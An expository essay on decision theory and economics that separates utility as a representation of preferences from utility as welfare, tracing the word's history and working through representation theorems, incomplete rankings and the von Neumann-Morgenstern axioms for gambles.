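# Utility as a description of what an agent optimises, and how it differs from welfare

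## What are the two things called utility?

In economics, decision theory and moral philosophy, "utility" has two technical meanings. In the first sense, it is a number that represents how an option ranks in a person's preferences, so one option has more utility for her than another if and only if she prefers it. In the second, it is how well her life goes, so the option with the most utility for her is the one that does her the most good. The sentence "she chose the option with the most utility for her" can therefore be true in one sense and false in the other.

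Utility in the representational sense concerns what a person prefers, while utility in the welfare sense concerns how well her life goes. A habit that the philosopher John Broome mentions in *Ethics out of Economics* (1999) illustrates how the two can differ. He brushes his teeth thoroughly twice a day because he believes that this protects them, but his dentist has begun to hint that it wears them out. Suppose the dentist is right, and another patient has the same habit for the same reason. Every morning she chooses the option with the most utility for her in the representational sense, since she prefers thorough brushing, but not in the welfare sense, since a quicker brushing would leave her better off.

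### The basic terms

A preference is an agent's ranking of one alternative against another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats preferences as subjective comparative evaluations. They are evaluations rather than statements of fact. They are subjective because they belong to an agent, either a person or a group, unlike the impersonal claim that X is better than Y. They are comparative because they relate two alternatives, whereas "good" and "wanted" apply to one at a time. In Broome's example, a thirsty guest wants water, cola and beer. A host who knows this still does not know what to pour, because he does not know which she wants most. Philosophers and economists dispute whether a preference is a state of mind or only a pattern in what someone chooses, but the definitions that follow hold either way.

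Logicians usually start from the relation "at least as good as". An agent strictly prefers A to B if she considers A at least as good as B but does not consider B at least as good as A. She is indifferent if she considers each at least as good as the other. The relation is a preference ordering if it is complete, meaning that she can compare any two alternatives, and transitive, meaning that if she considers A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, she also considers A at least as good as C.

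People often fall short of both conditions. Someone may be unable to say whether she would prefer the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda, which leaves her ranking incomplete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates a failure of transitivity with a thousand cups of coffee, the first without sugar and each of the others with one grain more than the cup before it. A drinker who cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups is indifferent between them. If her indifference were transitive, she would also be indifferent between the first cup and the last, but she prefers the first.

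An agent can be described as ranking worlds, where a world is a full description of how things are or turn out, including everything the agent cares about. Economists commonly have the agent rank bundles of goods instead, each written as a list of quantities, but this leaves out the results she cares about. Whether she prefers a batch of wood to a crate of bricks, for example, depends on whether she wants to keep warm or build a shelter. Some economists have tried to fix this by adding a function for what a household makes out of its goods, but such functions are very hard to determine, so it is simpler to let her rank worlds.

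A utility function u assigns a number to each world so that u(A) > u(B) if and only if the agent prefers A to B. A theorem specifies which preference orderings have such a function. By this definition, the preferences come first and the numbers describe them. Explaining someone's preference for A by its greater utility, in this sense, is therefore circular.

Welfare is how well things go for an individual. Other writers call it well-being, good or benefit. In everyday speech, "good for you" often has a narrow, prudential sense, as when people tell a friend who hates exercise that it is good for her. Broome uses the phrase more broadly to cover anything worth having, including fun that brings no later benefit. A person's tastes therefore affect her welfare. If kayaking thrills her more than climbing does, kayaking is better for her.

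Whether a person's welfare always agrees with her preferences depends on which theory of welfare is true. According to the preference-satisfaction theory, A is better for someone than B exactly when she prefers A to B, and it is better because she prefers it. Rival theories include hedonism, on which only pleasant and unpleasant experiences count. Even if the preference-satisfaction theory were true, "utility" would still have two meanings. Both would rank alternatives in the same order, but showing this would take an argument about welfare as well as the definitions.

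### From usefulness to a ranking

Neither technical meaning of "utility" is the plain English one, which is usefulness. Broome (1999) starts with that meaning in *Utility*, first published in 1991, and gives the example of the Australian "ute", a useful vehicle. Jeremy Bentham narrowed the word to one sort of usefulness, the property in an object "whereby it tends to produce benefit, advantage, pleasure, good, or happiness". For Bentham, utility was a property of things and actions, not the happiness they produced. His principle of utility was a rule for judging actions by their tendency to produce happiness. John Stuart Mill used "Utility" as a short name for that principle, also called the Greatest Happiness Principle.

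W. S. Jevons brought Bentham's definition into economics in *The Theory of Political Economy* (1871), saying that it perfectly expressed what economists meant by the term. According to Broome, economists after Jevons shifted the word's meaning from what promotes good to the good that results. Under Bentham's definition, a person's utility should be her usefulness in promoting good around her, but economists came to use the word for her own good. Translation has since made this usage look older than it is. Daniel Bernoulli's 1738 paper, an early work on the theory of choice under risk, used the Latin word *emolumentum*. The 1954 English translation has "utility", but Broome, in *Lessons from economics*, thinks "good", "benefit" or "wellbeing" would have been better.

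Through the nineteenth century and into the early twentieth, economists understood utility as satisfaction, which they treated as a quantity. *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* calls this concept clearly cardinal, meaning that utility has amounts and not only an order, since people can be more or less satisfied. Economists of the period largely agreed that people decide by seeking pleasure, and that it matters how much more pleasure one alternative yields than another. When they spoke of preference at all, they derived it from utility, holding that a person prefers X to Y if and only if X gives her more utility.

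Irving Fisher in 1892 and Vilfredo Pareto in 1909 criticised this picture on methodological grounds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pareto argued that nobody had an accurate way to measure quantities of pleasure, so social scientists should confine themselves to ranking alternatives. This made preference the fundamental notion, from which utility was derived. In 1934 John Hicks and R. G. D. Allen went further and argued for excluding cardinal utility from economics altogether, to rid the subject of psychological hedonism. Their theory still involved psychology, because its agents act purposefully and have preferences that are real mental evaluations.

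From the 1930s, economists used "utility" mostly for an ordering of preferences rather than a quantity of satisfaction. In this sense, saying that x has higher utility than y means only that the decision maker prefers x to y. Other work refined the concept without making it a measure of pleasure again. Frank Ramsey, and after him John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, used preferences among gambles to construct utilities in which the size of differences is meaningful, and Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to define preference by choice.

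A. C. Pigou, whom many regard as the founder of welfare economics, pointed out that the money a person will offer for a thing measures how strongly he desires it, which may differ from the satisfaction he will get from it. He blamed the term "utility" for obscuring the difference, because English speakers associate it with satisfaction. Other writers had tried "desirability" instead. Pigou preferred "desiredness" because he thought nobody could read an ethical implication into it (Benicourt, 2008, *Amartya Sen's Misleading Conception of Utilitarianism*), but his colleagues kept using "utility".

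### Both senses inside economics

Economists use the word "utility" both for a representation of preferences and for welfare, sometimes in the same argument. The two senses therefore do not divide by profession, either between decision theorists and economists or between economists and moral philosophers.

Economists use consumer theory, general equilibrium theory and game theory to predict or explain what people do, given their preferences. Broome cites standard works, including Gerard Debreu's *Theory of Value* (1959), in which utility is the value of a function that represents preferences. These theories do not require that people benefit from satisfying their preferences. The mathematics of a game is the same whether a player cares about her own income, a stranger's children or revenge.

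Welfare economics judges how good or bad policies and states of affairs are. It usually does this with a social welfare function, W(u1, u2, ..., un), which takes one number for each of n people and returns a value for the whole society. Economists call W utilitarian when it is the sum u1 + u2 + ... + un. Utilitarians value a state of affairs by adding up the well-being of everyone in it, so the label makes sense only if each u is somebody's well-being. Broome adds that the u's represent well-being even when W is not a sum.

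The difference matters when utilities are added across people. Suppose two people have utilities of 3 and 2 under one policy, and 2 and 4 under another. The sums are 5 and 6, so the second policy ranks higher. If the first person's utilities are multiplied by ten, they represent her preferences just as well, because she still gets the higher number from the policy she prefers. But the sums are now 32 and 24, so the first policy ranks higher. If utilities only represented preferences, the ranking would therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. An economist who adds them has to assume that they measure something comparable between people, and welfare is the natural candidate.

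Theorists of choice under risk also disagree about what "utility" means. Kenneth Arrow wrote in 1951 that the utility scale of von Neumann and Morgenstern "has nothing to do with welfare considerations". John Harsanyi, who worked with the same scale, asked in 1977 how he might compare the utility he would get from a new car with the utility a friend would get from a new sailboat. By "utility" he evidently meant benefit. According to Broome, few philosophers used the word for a person's good in 1991, but many now follow Harsanyi in doing so.

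### The dispute over the word

Broome first made this complaint in the original printing of *Utility* (1991), his essay tracing the word from Bentham, and he has repeated it since. He objects that using "utility" to mean a person's good is unnecessary, because English already has "good", "wellbeing", "benefit" and "better for". More seriously, he thinks the word's double use encourages economists' tendency to assume, mistakenly, that what someone prefers and what is better for her always coincide.

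Confusing the two can lead to the following argument. A person prefers A to B, so by definition A has more utility for her. Welfare economists take a person's utility to be her good, so A is better for her. Each step looks plausible, but the argument draws a conclusion about her welfare from a fact about her ranking without giving any reason to think that one is a guide to the other.

It is harder to establish whether economists were really misled in this way. Broome infers it from how they write. He says welfare economists pass from saying that a person prefers something to saying that she is better off with it, "almost without noticing it". But he also allows that an economist may hold the equivalence because she accepts the preference-satisfaction theory, or because she believes that people form their preferences by considering what is better for them. An economist with either reason has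 made no verbal mistake, though her reason may be a bad one. In 1999 Broome writes only that the ambiguity "may have lured some economists" into the preference-satisfaction theory unwittingly. The inference needs a further premise whether or not economists were misled.

Amartya Sen replied in the next issue of the same journal, *Economics and Philosophy*, with *Utility: Ideas and Terminology* (1991), and Broome answered him in *A Reply to Sen* (1991). Sen's books record several meanings of "utility". In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), he remarks that utilitarians gave the term meanings of its own. In *Development as Freedom* (1999), he writes that classical utilitarians meant pleasure, happiness or satisfaction, and that in modern forms of utilitarianism utility is often the fulfilment of desire or some representation of a person's choices.

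Happiness and the fulfilment of desire are rival accounts of welfare, or what makes a life go well, but a representation of someone's choices is not an account of welfare unless we also assume that people choose what is good for them. Sen was describing how others use the word "utility", and if his description is right, some utilitarians had replaced Bentham's happiness with a representation of behaviour.

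Benicourt disputes the description, quoting Bentham, Mill and Henry Sidgwick to show that all three made happiness, meaning pleasure and the absence of pain, their standard, and that none of them replaced it with the fulfilment of desire. She thinks Sen confuses economists' working hypothesis about what people do with philosophers' criterion of right and wrong. Her quotations are good evidence about these three writers, and they count against Sen's claim that the modern version goes back to Sidgwick. They are weaker evidence about the later writers Sen also had in mind, such as Ramsey, Harsanyi and R. M. Hare.

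### The representational sense today

In *Utility: Part I*, written for general readers, the economist David Friedman explains the representational sense of utility in terms of choice. If an apple has more utility to him than an orange, that means he will take the apple when given the choice. He expects people usually to choose what makes them happy, so he expects utility in this sense to be closely related to happiness, but not identical to it. He gives the example of a person who is going to die in six months. Months of warning would be very unpleasant, so if utility were happiness, a completely unexpected death would have more utility. Many people would still choose to know, because they have projects to finish and things to say to their children.

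The case separates utility from happiness but not quite from welfare, because someone who rejects hedonism can think the life with the warning goes better, even with its unhappy months. Friedman describes the philosophers' sense of utility as something close to pleasure or happiness, but many philosophers mean something broader.

He acknowledges more openly than most that when economists advise people to abolish tariffs or price controls, their conclusions usually depend on the assumption that maximising utility in the economist's sense will also maximise it in the philosopher's sense. Alfred Marshall made that utilitarian foundation explicit a little over a century ago, but many of his successors leave it unstated.

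Writers on artificial agents have their own convention for the word "utility". LessWrong's *Utility*, a 2015 entry on a forum about rationality and artificial intelligence, reserves it for a goal that an artificial agent holds. Its standard example is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary machine that assigns one outcome higher utility than another if and only if it contains more paperclips. The entry states that utility in this sense is not normative, so higher utility does not imply that the paperclips are good for the machine or that there ought to be more of them.

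The convention requires more than a ranking, however. The agent must choose by consequences, have probabilistic beliefs about them, and have some measure of how much better one outcome is than another, so that it can weigh a large chance of a small gain against a small chance of a large loss. Humans, the usual subjects of utility theory in economics, do not necessarily meet these conditions. They may value the same interval between two outcomes differently depending on whether it is described as a loss or a gain, so LessWrong advises against ascribing utilities over complicated outcomes to them without further justification. LessWrong uses a separate word, "value", for what people want or should want.

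## How does a utility function represent a ranking of worlds?

A utility function gives the higher number to the world that an agent prefers. To cover indifference as well, write x ≽ y when she considers x at least as good as y. A function u represents her ranking when, for every pair of worlds x and y,

u(x) ≥ u(y) if and only if x ≽ y.

Two worlds therefore get the same number exactly when she is indifferent between them.

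Only a complete and transitive ranking can have a utility function. Of any two real numbers, one is at least as large as the other, so a ranking that matches the numbers must compare every pair of worlds. It must also be transitive, because the ordering of numbers by size is transitive. Every complete and transitive ranking of finitely many worlds has a utility function, but some complete and transitive rankings of infinitely many worlds do not.

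### Counting the worlds below

The ordinal representation theorem in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* covers the case of finitely many worlds. One way to prove it is to set each world's utility to the number of worlds the agent ranks strictly below it.

Suppose x ≽ y. By transitivity, any world ranked strictly below y is also strictly below x. Every world that counts towards y's number therefore counts towards x's, so u(x) ≥ u(y). Now suppose that x ≽ y is false. By completeness, she strictly prefers y to x. Every world below x is then also below y, so y's count includes all the worlds in x's count plus x itself, and u(y) exceeds u(x) by at least one. Therefore u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when x ≽ y, as the definition requires.

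An agent choosing among four worlds might prefer w1 to w2, be indifferent between w2 and w3, and prefer both w2 and w3 to w4. If each world's utility is the number of worlds ranked below it, the utilities of w1, w2, w3 and w4 are 3, 1, 1 and 0.

Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, prove the theorem differently. They remove the worst alternatives first, then the worst of what remains, and so on, and number each alternative by the stage at which they remove it. For the same four worlds, this gives 3, 2, 2 and 1. A third assignment, 3, 2, 2 and 0, also keeps the worlds in order.

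| Assignment | w1 | w2 | w3 | w4 | Gap from w1 to w2 | Gap from w2 to w4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count the worlds below | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Remove the worst in stages | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Third assignment | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

All three represent her ranking equally well, yet the gap between w1 and w2 is larger than the gap between w2 and w4 in the first row, equal to it in the second and smaller in the third. The ranking doesn't determine which is right, so on this evidence it makes no sense to ask whether she prefers w1 to w2 by more than she prefers w2 to w4. The signs of the numbers are also meaningless. Osborne and Rubinstein give the utilities 5, −1, −1 and −17 to four alternatives ranked in the same pattern, and the −1 does not mean that the agent thinks the middle two are bad.

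Utility here is ordinal, meaning that only the order of the numbers matters. If u represents a ranking, so does f(u) for any increasing function f, such as 3u − 7. Conversely, if u and v represent the same ranking, then v = f(u) for some function f that is increasing on the values u takes. Squaring preserves the ranking when all the utilities are positive, but it can fail when some are negative, since it would put −17 above 5. Many different functions can represent the same ranking because Osborne and Rubinstein's model includes statements like "I prefer a to b", but not that someone likes a much better than b, or loves one and hates the other. To give meaning to the size of the gaps between utilities, decision theorists need further information, usually the agent's preferences among gambles.

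### Infinitely many worlds

Counting fails when infinitely many worlds rank below a given one. If the worlds can still be put in a list, with a first, a second, a third and so on, we can assign numbers by going down the list. If the agent is indifferent between a new world and an earlier one, the new world gets the same number. Otherwise, it gets a number that fits its rank among the earlier worlds. Such a number always exists because there is another real number between any two.

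Some rankings cannot be represented using only whole-number utilities. One of Osborne and Rubinstein's exercises has an agent who ranks the positive integers, preferring every even number to every odd one and, within each group, the larger to the smaller. She ranks every odd number after 1 above 1 but below 2, so infinitely many whole numbers would have to lie between u(1) and u(2), which is impossible. A utility function that also uses fractions can represent her ranking by assigning each odd number n the utility 1 − 1/n, which is always less than 1, and each even number its own value.

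A complete and transitive ranking may have no utility function when it covers an infinite set that is too large to list. The standard example is a lexicographic ordering, which compares alternatives as a dictionary orders words, by the first feature and then, only if they tie, by the second. Suppose that worlds differ only in safety and comfort, each measured by a real number from 0 to 1. An official always prefers the safer world, however small the difference, and prefers the more comfortable one only when two worlds are equally safe. His ranking is complete and transitive.

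Suppose, for contradiction, that some function u represents his ranking:

1. For each level of safety a, he prefers the world (a, 1) to the world (a, 0), so u(a, 1) > u(a, 0). Between these two utilities lies an interval of numbers.
2. If b is a higher level of safety than a, he prefers (b, 0) to (a, 1), so u(b, 0) > u(a, 1). The interval for b therefore lies wholly above the interval for a.
3. Every interval contains a rational number, that is, a fraction of two whole numbers. Choose one for each level of safety. Since the intervals do not overlap, different levels get different rationals.
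4. This pairs every real number from 0 to 1 with a rational of its own. But the rationals can be listed, and Georg Cantor's diagonal argument shows that the real numbers from 0 to 1 cannot, so no such pairing exists.

So no such utility function u exists. The proof also covers the whole plane, since a utility function for the plane would also work for the square inside it. Osborne and Rubinstein credit the result to a 1954 footnote by Gerard Debreu.

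A utility function can sometimes represent a ranking that gives one feature absolute priority. Osborne and Rubinstein describe a filmgoer who wants to sit as far back as possible and, within a row, as far left as possible, in a cinema with 40 rows of 50 seats. The function 50r − c + 1, where r is the row and c the column, represents her ranking. Moving back one row adds 50 points and changing columns adds at most 49, so a better column can never outweigh a better row. No such multiplier works for the official's ranking, because differences in safety can be arbitrarily small and each must still outweigh the largest difference in comfort.

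Debreu avoids the problem by requiring the ranking to be continuous. A ranking is continuous if, whenever the agent prefers x to y, she also prefers every world close enough to x to every world close enough to y. The official's ranking is not continuous. He prefers (0.5, 1) to (0.5, 0), but any increase in the safety of the second world, however small, reverses his preference. Debreu proved that any complete, transitive and continuous ranking has a continuous utility function if the alternatives form a convex set in a finite-dimensional space. A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points.

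Continuity helps because it makes a list of landmarks sufficient. When she prefers x to y, some landmark on the list lies strictly between them in her ranking. The proof assigns numbers to the landmarks one at a time, then fits the other points in between. No such list works for the official, because the only worlds he ranks between (a, 1) and (a, 0) have safety level a. Each safety level would need its own landmark, and there are too many levels to list.

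The continuity condition is sufficient but not necessary. Someone who cares only about how many full hours she sleeps is indifferent between 7.2 and 7.9 hours but prefers 8 to either. Her ranking is not continuous, because it jumps at 8, but a utility function equal to the number of full hours still represents it.

Textbooks have sometimes missed the need for a further condition. Varma (1989), in *Where Utility Functions Do Not Exist*, criticises finance texts, among them Fama and Miller's, for treating comparability and transitivity as enough to guarantee a utility function when the alternatives are lists of real numbers. He points out that a utility function can fail to exist even with only one good. Set theory allows each point on a line to be paired with its own point in the plane, and if the points on the line are ranked in the lexicographic order of their partners, no utility function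 represents the ranking. No real shopper has preferences like that, so the correction matters more to the statement of the theorem than to its use in finance. The official's ranking is less exotic, since people do sometimes claim that one value takes absolute priority over another.

### Maximising utility

When u represents an agent's ranking, a world has the highest utility among those available exactly when she considers it at least as good as every other available world. So "she maximises utility" means, by definition, that she chooses an available world that she ranks highest.

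In the representational sense, utility describes an agent's preferences. It is not a special good that people pursue behind all the ordinary ones, although the phrase makes it sound like one. The agent with the four worlds wants w1, for whatever reasons she has, and the 3 beside w1 is part of the description of her preferences. If a theorist writes 300 instead, the agent gains nothing.

Sometimes the number does measure something the agent wants. If a basketball coach always prefers the taller player, height represents his ranking, and height may well be what he wants. But the cube of height represents the same ranking, and so might some other quantity that rises with height among the players he is considering. The ranking alone therefore doesn't show that he cares about height itself. When Osborne and Rubinstein describe someone by a utility function, they mean only that her preferences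 can be derived from it, not that she derives them that way.

It is not true by definition that an agent chooses from the top of her ranking. She may be unaware that a better option is available, or settle for one that is good enough. Nor is it true by definition that she has a complete and transitive ranking. Osborne and Rubinstein tested this with an online questionnaire about nine holiday packages, which differed in city, hotel, food and price. Respondents answered 36 questions, each comparing two packages. By April 2018 about 1,300 people had answered, and only 15% of them never violated transitivity. The median respondent was inconsistent on 6 of the 84 possible sets of three packages.

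Two of the nine packages were the same weekend in Paris with its features listed in a different order. Almost everyone was indifferent between them, yet a quarter of respondents violated transitivity when comparing both with a third package. The questionnaire was long and tiring, and the respondents were not spending their own money, so it may exaggerate how inconsistent people are when they buy a holiday. Still, the results show that a utility function is an idealisation even when there are only nine alternatives.

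### Bundles and worlds

The theorems apply to a ranking of anything, including the bundles of goods in consumer theory. Barten and Böhm (2014), in *Consumer Theory*, define a consumer's demand as the bundle he most prefers among those he can afford. They note that much of the theory, especially earlier work, instead describes the consumer as maximising utility.

Suppose the function u = xy represents a shopper's ranking of bundles of x kilos of bread and y litres of milk, where x and y are positive. Bread costs 1 a kilo, milk costs 2 a litre, and she has 12 to spend. If she spends it all, x = 12 − 2y, so she maximises (12 − 2y)y, which is highest at y = 3. She buys 6 kilos of bread and 3 litres of milk, for a utility of 18. Spending the 12 on 4 kilos and 4 litres, or on 8 kilos and 2 litres, would give a utility of only 16.

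The function v = ln x + ln y also describes her preferences. Since v is the natural logarithm of xy, and the logarithm is an increasing function, v ranks every pair of bundles as u does. The best affordable bundle is still 6 kilos and 3 litres, with a utility of about 2.89 against 2.77 for its neighbours. At any prices and any budget, she makes the same choices under v as under u.

The two functions do differ over the value of extra bread. With 3 litres of milk, each further kilo of bread adds 3 to u, however much she already has, but adds less and less to v. Her ranking therefore doesn't determine whether bread has diminishing marginal utility for her, meaning that each extra kilo adds less than the one before. That depends on the choice of function. The rate at which she would exchange one good for the other does not. Under both functions, a small amount of extra bread compensates her for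 losing y/x times as much milk. At her chosen bundle, this rate is half a litre of milk per kilo of bread, which equals the ratio of the prices.

Economists usually also assume that a consumer prefers any bundle with more of one good and no less of the others. This restricts what she can want. It rules out a ranking on which a third litre of milk makes a bundle worse, although such a ranking could be complete and transitive. The general theory restricts only the form of a ranking, not its content, so a person who consistently sought her own suffering could satisfy it.

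The general theory also has reason to rank something larger than a bundle. Ask whether Jack prefers two scoops of ice cream to one. He does when he is hungry. After a large dinner he prefers one, and also when he is on a diet, or when the second scoop is likely to drip on a good suit. If the alternatives are simply "one scoop" and "two scoops", his ranking has to put each above the other. The conflict goes away once the alternatives include the dinner, but then the diet can reverse his preference, and after that the suit. The process stops only when each alternative includes everything that matters to him, and an alternative like that is a world. (Finer descriptions can also rescue consistency too cheaply, by making any behaviour at all look consistent.)

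Bradley (2014), in *Decision Theory*, finds the same problem in the work of Leonard Savage, whose account of choice under uncertainty became standard. Savage requires a consequence to be equally desirable however the rest of the world turns out. Paying for a bus ticket doesn't meet this requirement, because it is trivial in an ordinary week but a serious loss in a week with a medical emergency. Savage knew of the difficulty and distinguished "small-world" decision problems from "grand-world" ones, but according to Bradley, he never found a satisfactory way to convert grand-world problems into small-world ones.

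Ranking whole worlds also removes an ambiguity about what someone is comparing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who prefers having a dog to having a cat. She may mean that she would rather have only a dog than only a cat, but if she already has a cat, she may mean that she would rather have both than only the cat. Two different worlds cannot both be actual, so a preference between them has only one reading. Some logicians therefore start with a ranking of worlds and derive preferences between less specific states of affairs from it, using a rule that selects which worlds to compare.

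No one can carry out such a ranking in full. Bradley thinks a good description of a decision should include only the features on which the choice depends. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella needs to consider rain but not dust storms on Mars. Other writers, following Herbert Simon's work on bounded rationality, would build the theory from smaller alternatives that cover only what the agent is considering. This is more realistic, but it brings back Jack's problem whenever a neglected feature turns out to matter. Worlds are best understood as the limit that these smaller descriptions approximate.

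### Rankings with gaps

Completeness is the harder of the two conditions to defend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it plausible when the alternatives are alike, such as investment portfolios, but doubtful when an agent must compare two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty. Bradley denies that rationality requires completeness. People often do not need to reach a judgement, and sometimes they should not, for example when decisive information is about to arrive. Theorists assume completeness partly because it makes representation theorems much easier to prove.

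The small-improvement argument is a way to tell a gap in a ranking from indifference. Suppose a graduate is choosing between a career in law and one in music, and prefers neither to the other. She would, however, prefer the legal career with an extra £500 in salary to the original legal career. If she were indifferent between law and music, transitivity would require her to prefer the improved legal career to music as well. But she may still prefer neither. In that case she was not indifferent, and her ranking has a gap.

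One reply is that the graduate has a preference between law and music but has not yet discovered it. Some gaps are certainly of this sort, and reflection or new information would settle them in one particular way. The argument cannot rule this out, since someone unsure of her own ranking would react to the £500 the same way. But the graduate might know all she could about both careers and still have no preference, because she has no common measure for what they offer. Another reply is that indifference need not be transitive, as the coffee drinker seems to show when neighbouring cups taste the same to her. That explanation fits poorly here, because the graduate notices the £500.

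No single utility function can represent a ranking like hers. It would have to give law a higher number than music, a lower one, or the same one, and each option would imply a preference or an indifference that she does not have. A partial remedy is a function that gives A a higher number than B whenever she prefers A, but then a higher number for A would not always mean that she prefers it.

A set of functions does better. Let her consider A at least as good as B exactly when every function in the set gives A at least as high a number as B. For the graduate, two functions are enough:

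| Function | Law | Law with £500 more | Music |
|---|---|---|---|
| u1 | 5 | 6 | 10 |
| u2 | 9 | 10 | 5 |

Both functions rank the improved legal career above the original, so she prefers the improved one. They rank music and law in different orders, so she has no preference between music and either version of law. Robert Aumann showed in 1962 that, under fairly wide conditions, the full set of one-directional functions is enough to recover an incomplete ranking.

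The functions in such a set can represent different people's rankings. Osborne and Rubinstein give the example of a parent who considers one option at least as good as another only when all her children do. If each child has a complete and transitive ranking, the parent's ranking is transitive, but it has a gap wherever two children disagree. The functions can also represent different ways a person might fill the gaps in her own ranking. Many decision theorists, following Richard Jeffrey, require only that some consistent way of filling them exists. Bradley considers this the best reason for studying complete rankings, but not a decisive one, because a person who later finds an inconsistency can revise her earlier judgements.

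Incompleteness also changes what it means to choose well. If a ranking is complete, an option is at least as good as every alternative exactly when the agent prefers no alternative to it. When the graduate is offered all three careers, none is at least as good as both of the others, but she prefers no other option to music or to the improved legal career. Bradley's weaker condition for choice based on preference therefore allows her to take either of these and excludes only the original legal career. She can apply this condition without a utility function, but a series of choices that each satisfy it may leave her with something she likes less than what she started with. Money-pump arguments rely on this possibility. "She maximises utility" is no longer true by definition, because u1 ranks music higher, u2 ranks law higher, and her preferences do not single out either function as hers.

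## What do the numbers mean when the choices are gambles?

Only the order of utilities matters when an agent chooses among worlds she is certain to get, but the order is not enough when she chooses among gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* shows this with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. She most prefers staying dry with her hands free, then staying dry while carrying the umbrella, then getting wet. Suppose she chooses by expected utility, the average of the utilities of an option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If the utilities are 10, 5 and 0, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4, so she takes it. If they are 8, 4 and 2, taking it has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 2 = 4.4, so she leaves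 it.

Both sets of numbers rank the outcomes in the same order, but they imply different choices when rain is uncertain. The first walker leaves the umbrella at home whenever the chance of rain is below one half, and the second whenever it is below two thirds.

Daniel Bernoulli was already averaging utilities in 1738. He observed that a rich man may sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for a lottery ticket with an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing, while a pauper may not, although the ticket pays 10,000 on average. He concluded that an extra ducat is worth less to a person the more he has. This explanation assumes that money has a measurable value to someone before he gambles with it, and economists had abandoned such measurable values by the 1940s. Quiggin (2002), in *Expected utility*, notes that cardinal utility came back almost at once. It returned in 1944, when von Neumann and Morgenstern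 derived the numbers from preferences among gambles in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*.

### The four axioms

A patient with a bad knee could end up running again, walking without pain, or limping as she does now. These outcomes differ in nothing else she cares about. Physiotherapy is certain to let her walk without pain. Surgery would leave her either running or limping, with probabilities she knows.

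A gamble assigns probabilities to worlds. A single world counts as a gamble that gives that world a probability of 1, and the prizes of a gamble can themselves be gambles. Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed that an agent's preferences among gambles satisfy four axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) states them roughly as follows.

**Completeness** requires that the agent can compare any two gambles. The patient must be able to compare physiotherapy with surgery at every possible success rate. She must also be able to rank gambles that no hospital offers, such as a 40% chance of a banana and a 60% chance of a coin toss between a million dollars and death. This is a much stronger requirement than a complete ranking of the three worlds, because even three worlds can be combined into infinitely many gambles.

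**Transitivity** is the same condition as for worlds, applied to gambles. If the patient prefers surgery with a 90% success rate to physiotherapy, and physiotherapy to surgery with a 70% success rate, she must prefer the 90% operation to the 70% one. Warren Quinn's self-torturer is a well-known challenge to this axiom. He wears a device that gives him electric shocks. Its dial runs from 0 to 1,000, and he receives $10,000 each time he turns it up by one. He cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so he prefers each setting to the one before. But setting 1,000 is agony, and he does not prefer it to setting 0.

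**Continuity.** If she considers L1 at least as good as L2, and L2 at least as good as L3, some gamble between L1 and L3 is exactly as good to her as L2. For the patient, this means that surgery has some success rate at which she is indifferent between it and physiotherapy. Someone who thinks eternal life infinitely better than any earthly good violates the axiom. She prefers £10 to nothing, so she would keep the £10 if giving it up brought no chance of eternal life. But she would give it up for any chance above zero, so no probability makes her indifferent.

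**Independence.** For any gambles L1, L2 and L3 and any probability p above zero, she considers L1 at least as good as L2 if and only if she considers "L1 with probability p, otherwise L3" at least as good as "L2 with probability p, otherwise L3". Suppose the patient prefers physiotherapy to surgery with a 70% success rate, and then learns that the hospital will toss a coin to decide whether to treat her. Independence requires her still to prefer physiotherapy, which now means preferring a 50% chance of walking to a 35% chance of running, with limping as the alternative in both cases. The rationale is that if she isn't treated, she limps whichever treatment she chose, so only the case where she is treated can give her a reason to choose between them.

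The expected utility of a gamble L that yields world x1 with probability p1, and so on, is EU(L) = p1u(x1) + ... + pnu(xn). The theorem is that if an agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms, there is a utility function u such that she considers L at least as good as M exactly when EU(L) ≥ EU(M). Any other function that represents her preferences in this way is a positive affine transformation of u, meaning it equals au + c for some numbers a > 0 and c.

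### Building the numbers

The proof constructs the function from the agent's own comparisons. When there is a best world and a worst one, it goes as follows:

1. Give the best world a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. For the patient, these are running and limping.
2. For any other world, find the chance of the best world, with the worst as the alternative, that she ranks level with it. Continuity guarantees that such a chance exists. Independence guarantees that there is only one, because it implies that she prefers a higher chance of the best world to a lower one. That chance is the world's utility. If the patient is indifferent between walking for certain and an 80% chance of running, walking has a utility of 0.8.
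3. To value a gamble with several outcomes, replace each outcome with the gamble between best and worst that is level with it. By independence, she is indifferent to each replacement. Suppose a new operation offers a 50% chance of running, a 30% chance of walking and a 20% chance of limping. Replacing "walking" with an 80% chance of running turns this into a 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 74% chance of running, with limping as the alternative.
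4. Every gamble now amounts to some overall chance of the best world, and she prefers the gamble with the higher chance. That chance is also the gamble's expected utility, since 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.74.

The patient therefore prefers physiotherapy (0.8) to the new operation (0.74), and both to surgery with a 70% success rate. The third step assumes that she cares only about the overall probabilities, not about how many stages of chance produce them. Von Neumann and Morgenstern build this assumption into their description of gambles, but people do not always treat staged and unstaged gambles alike.

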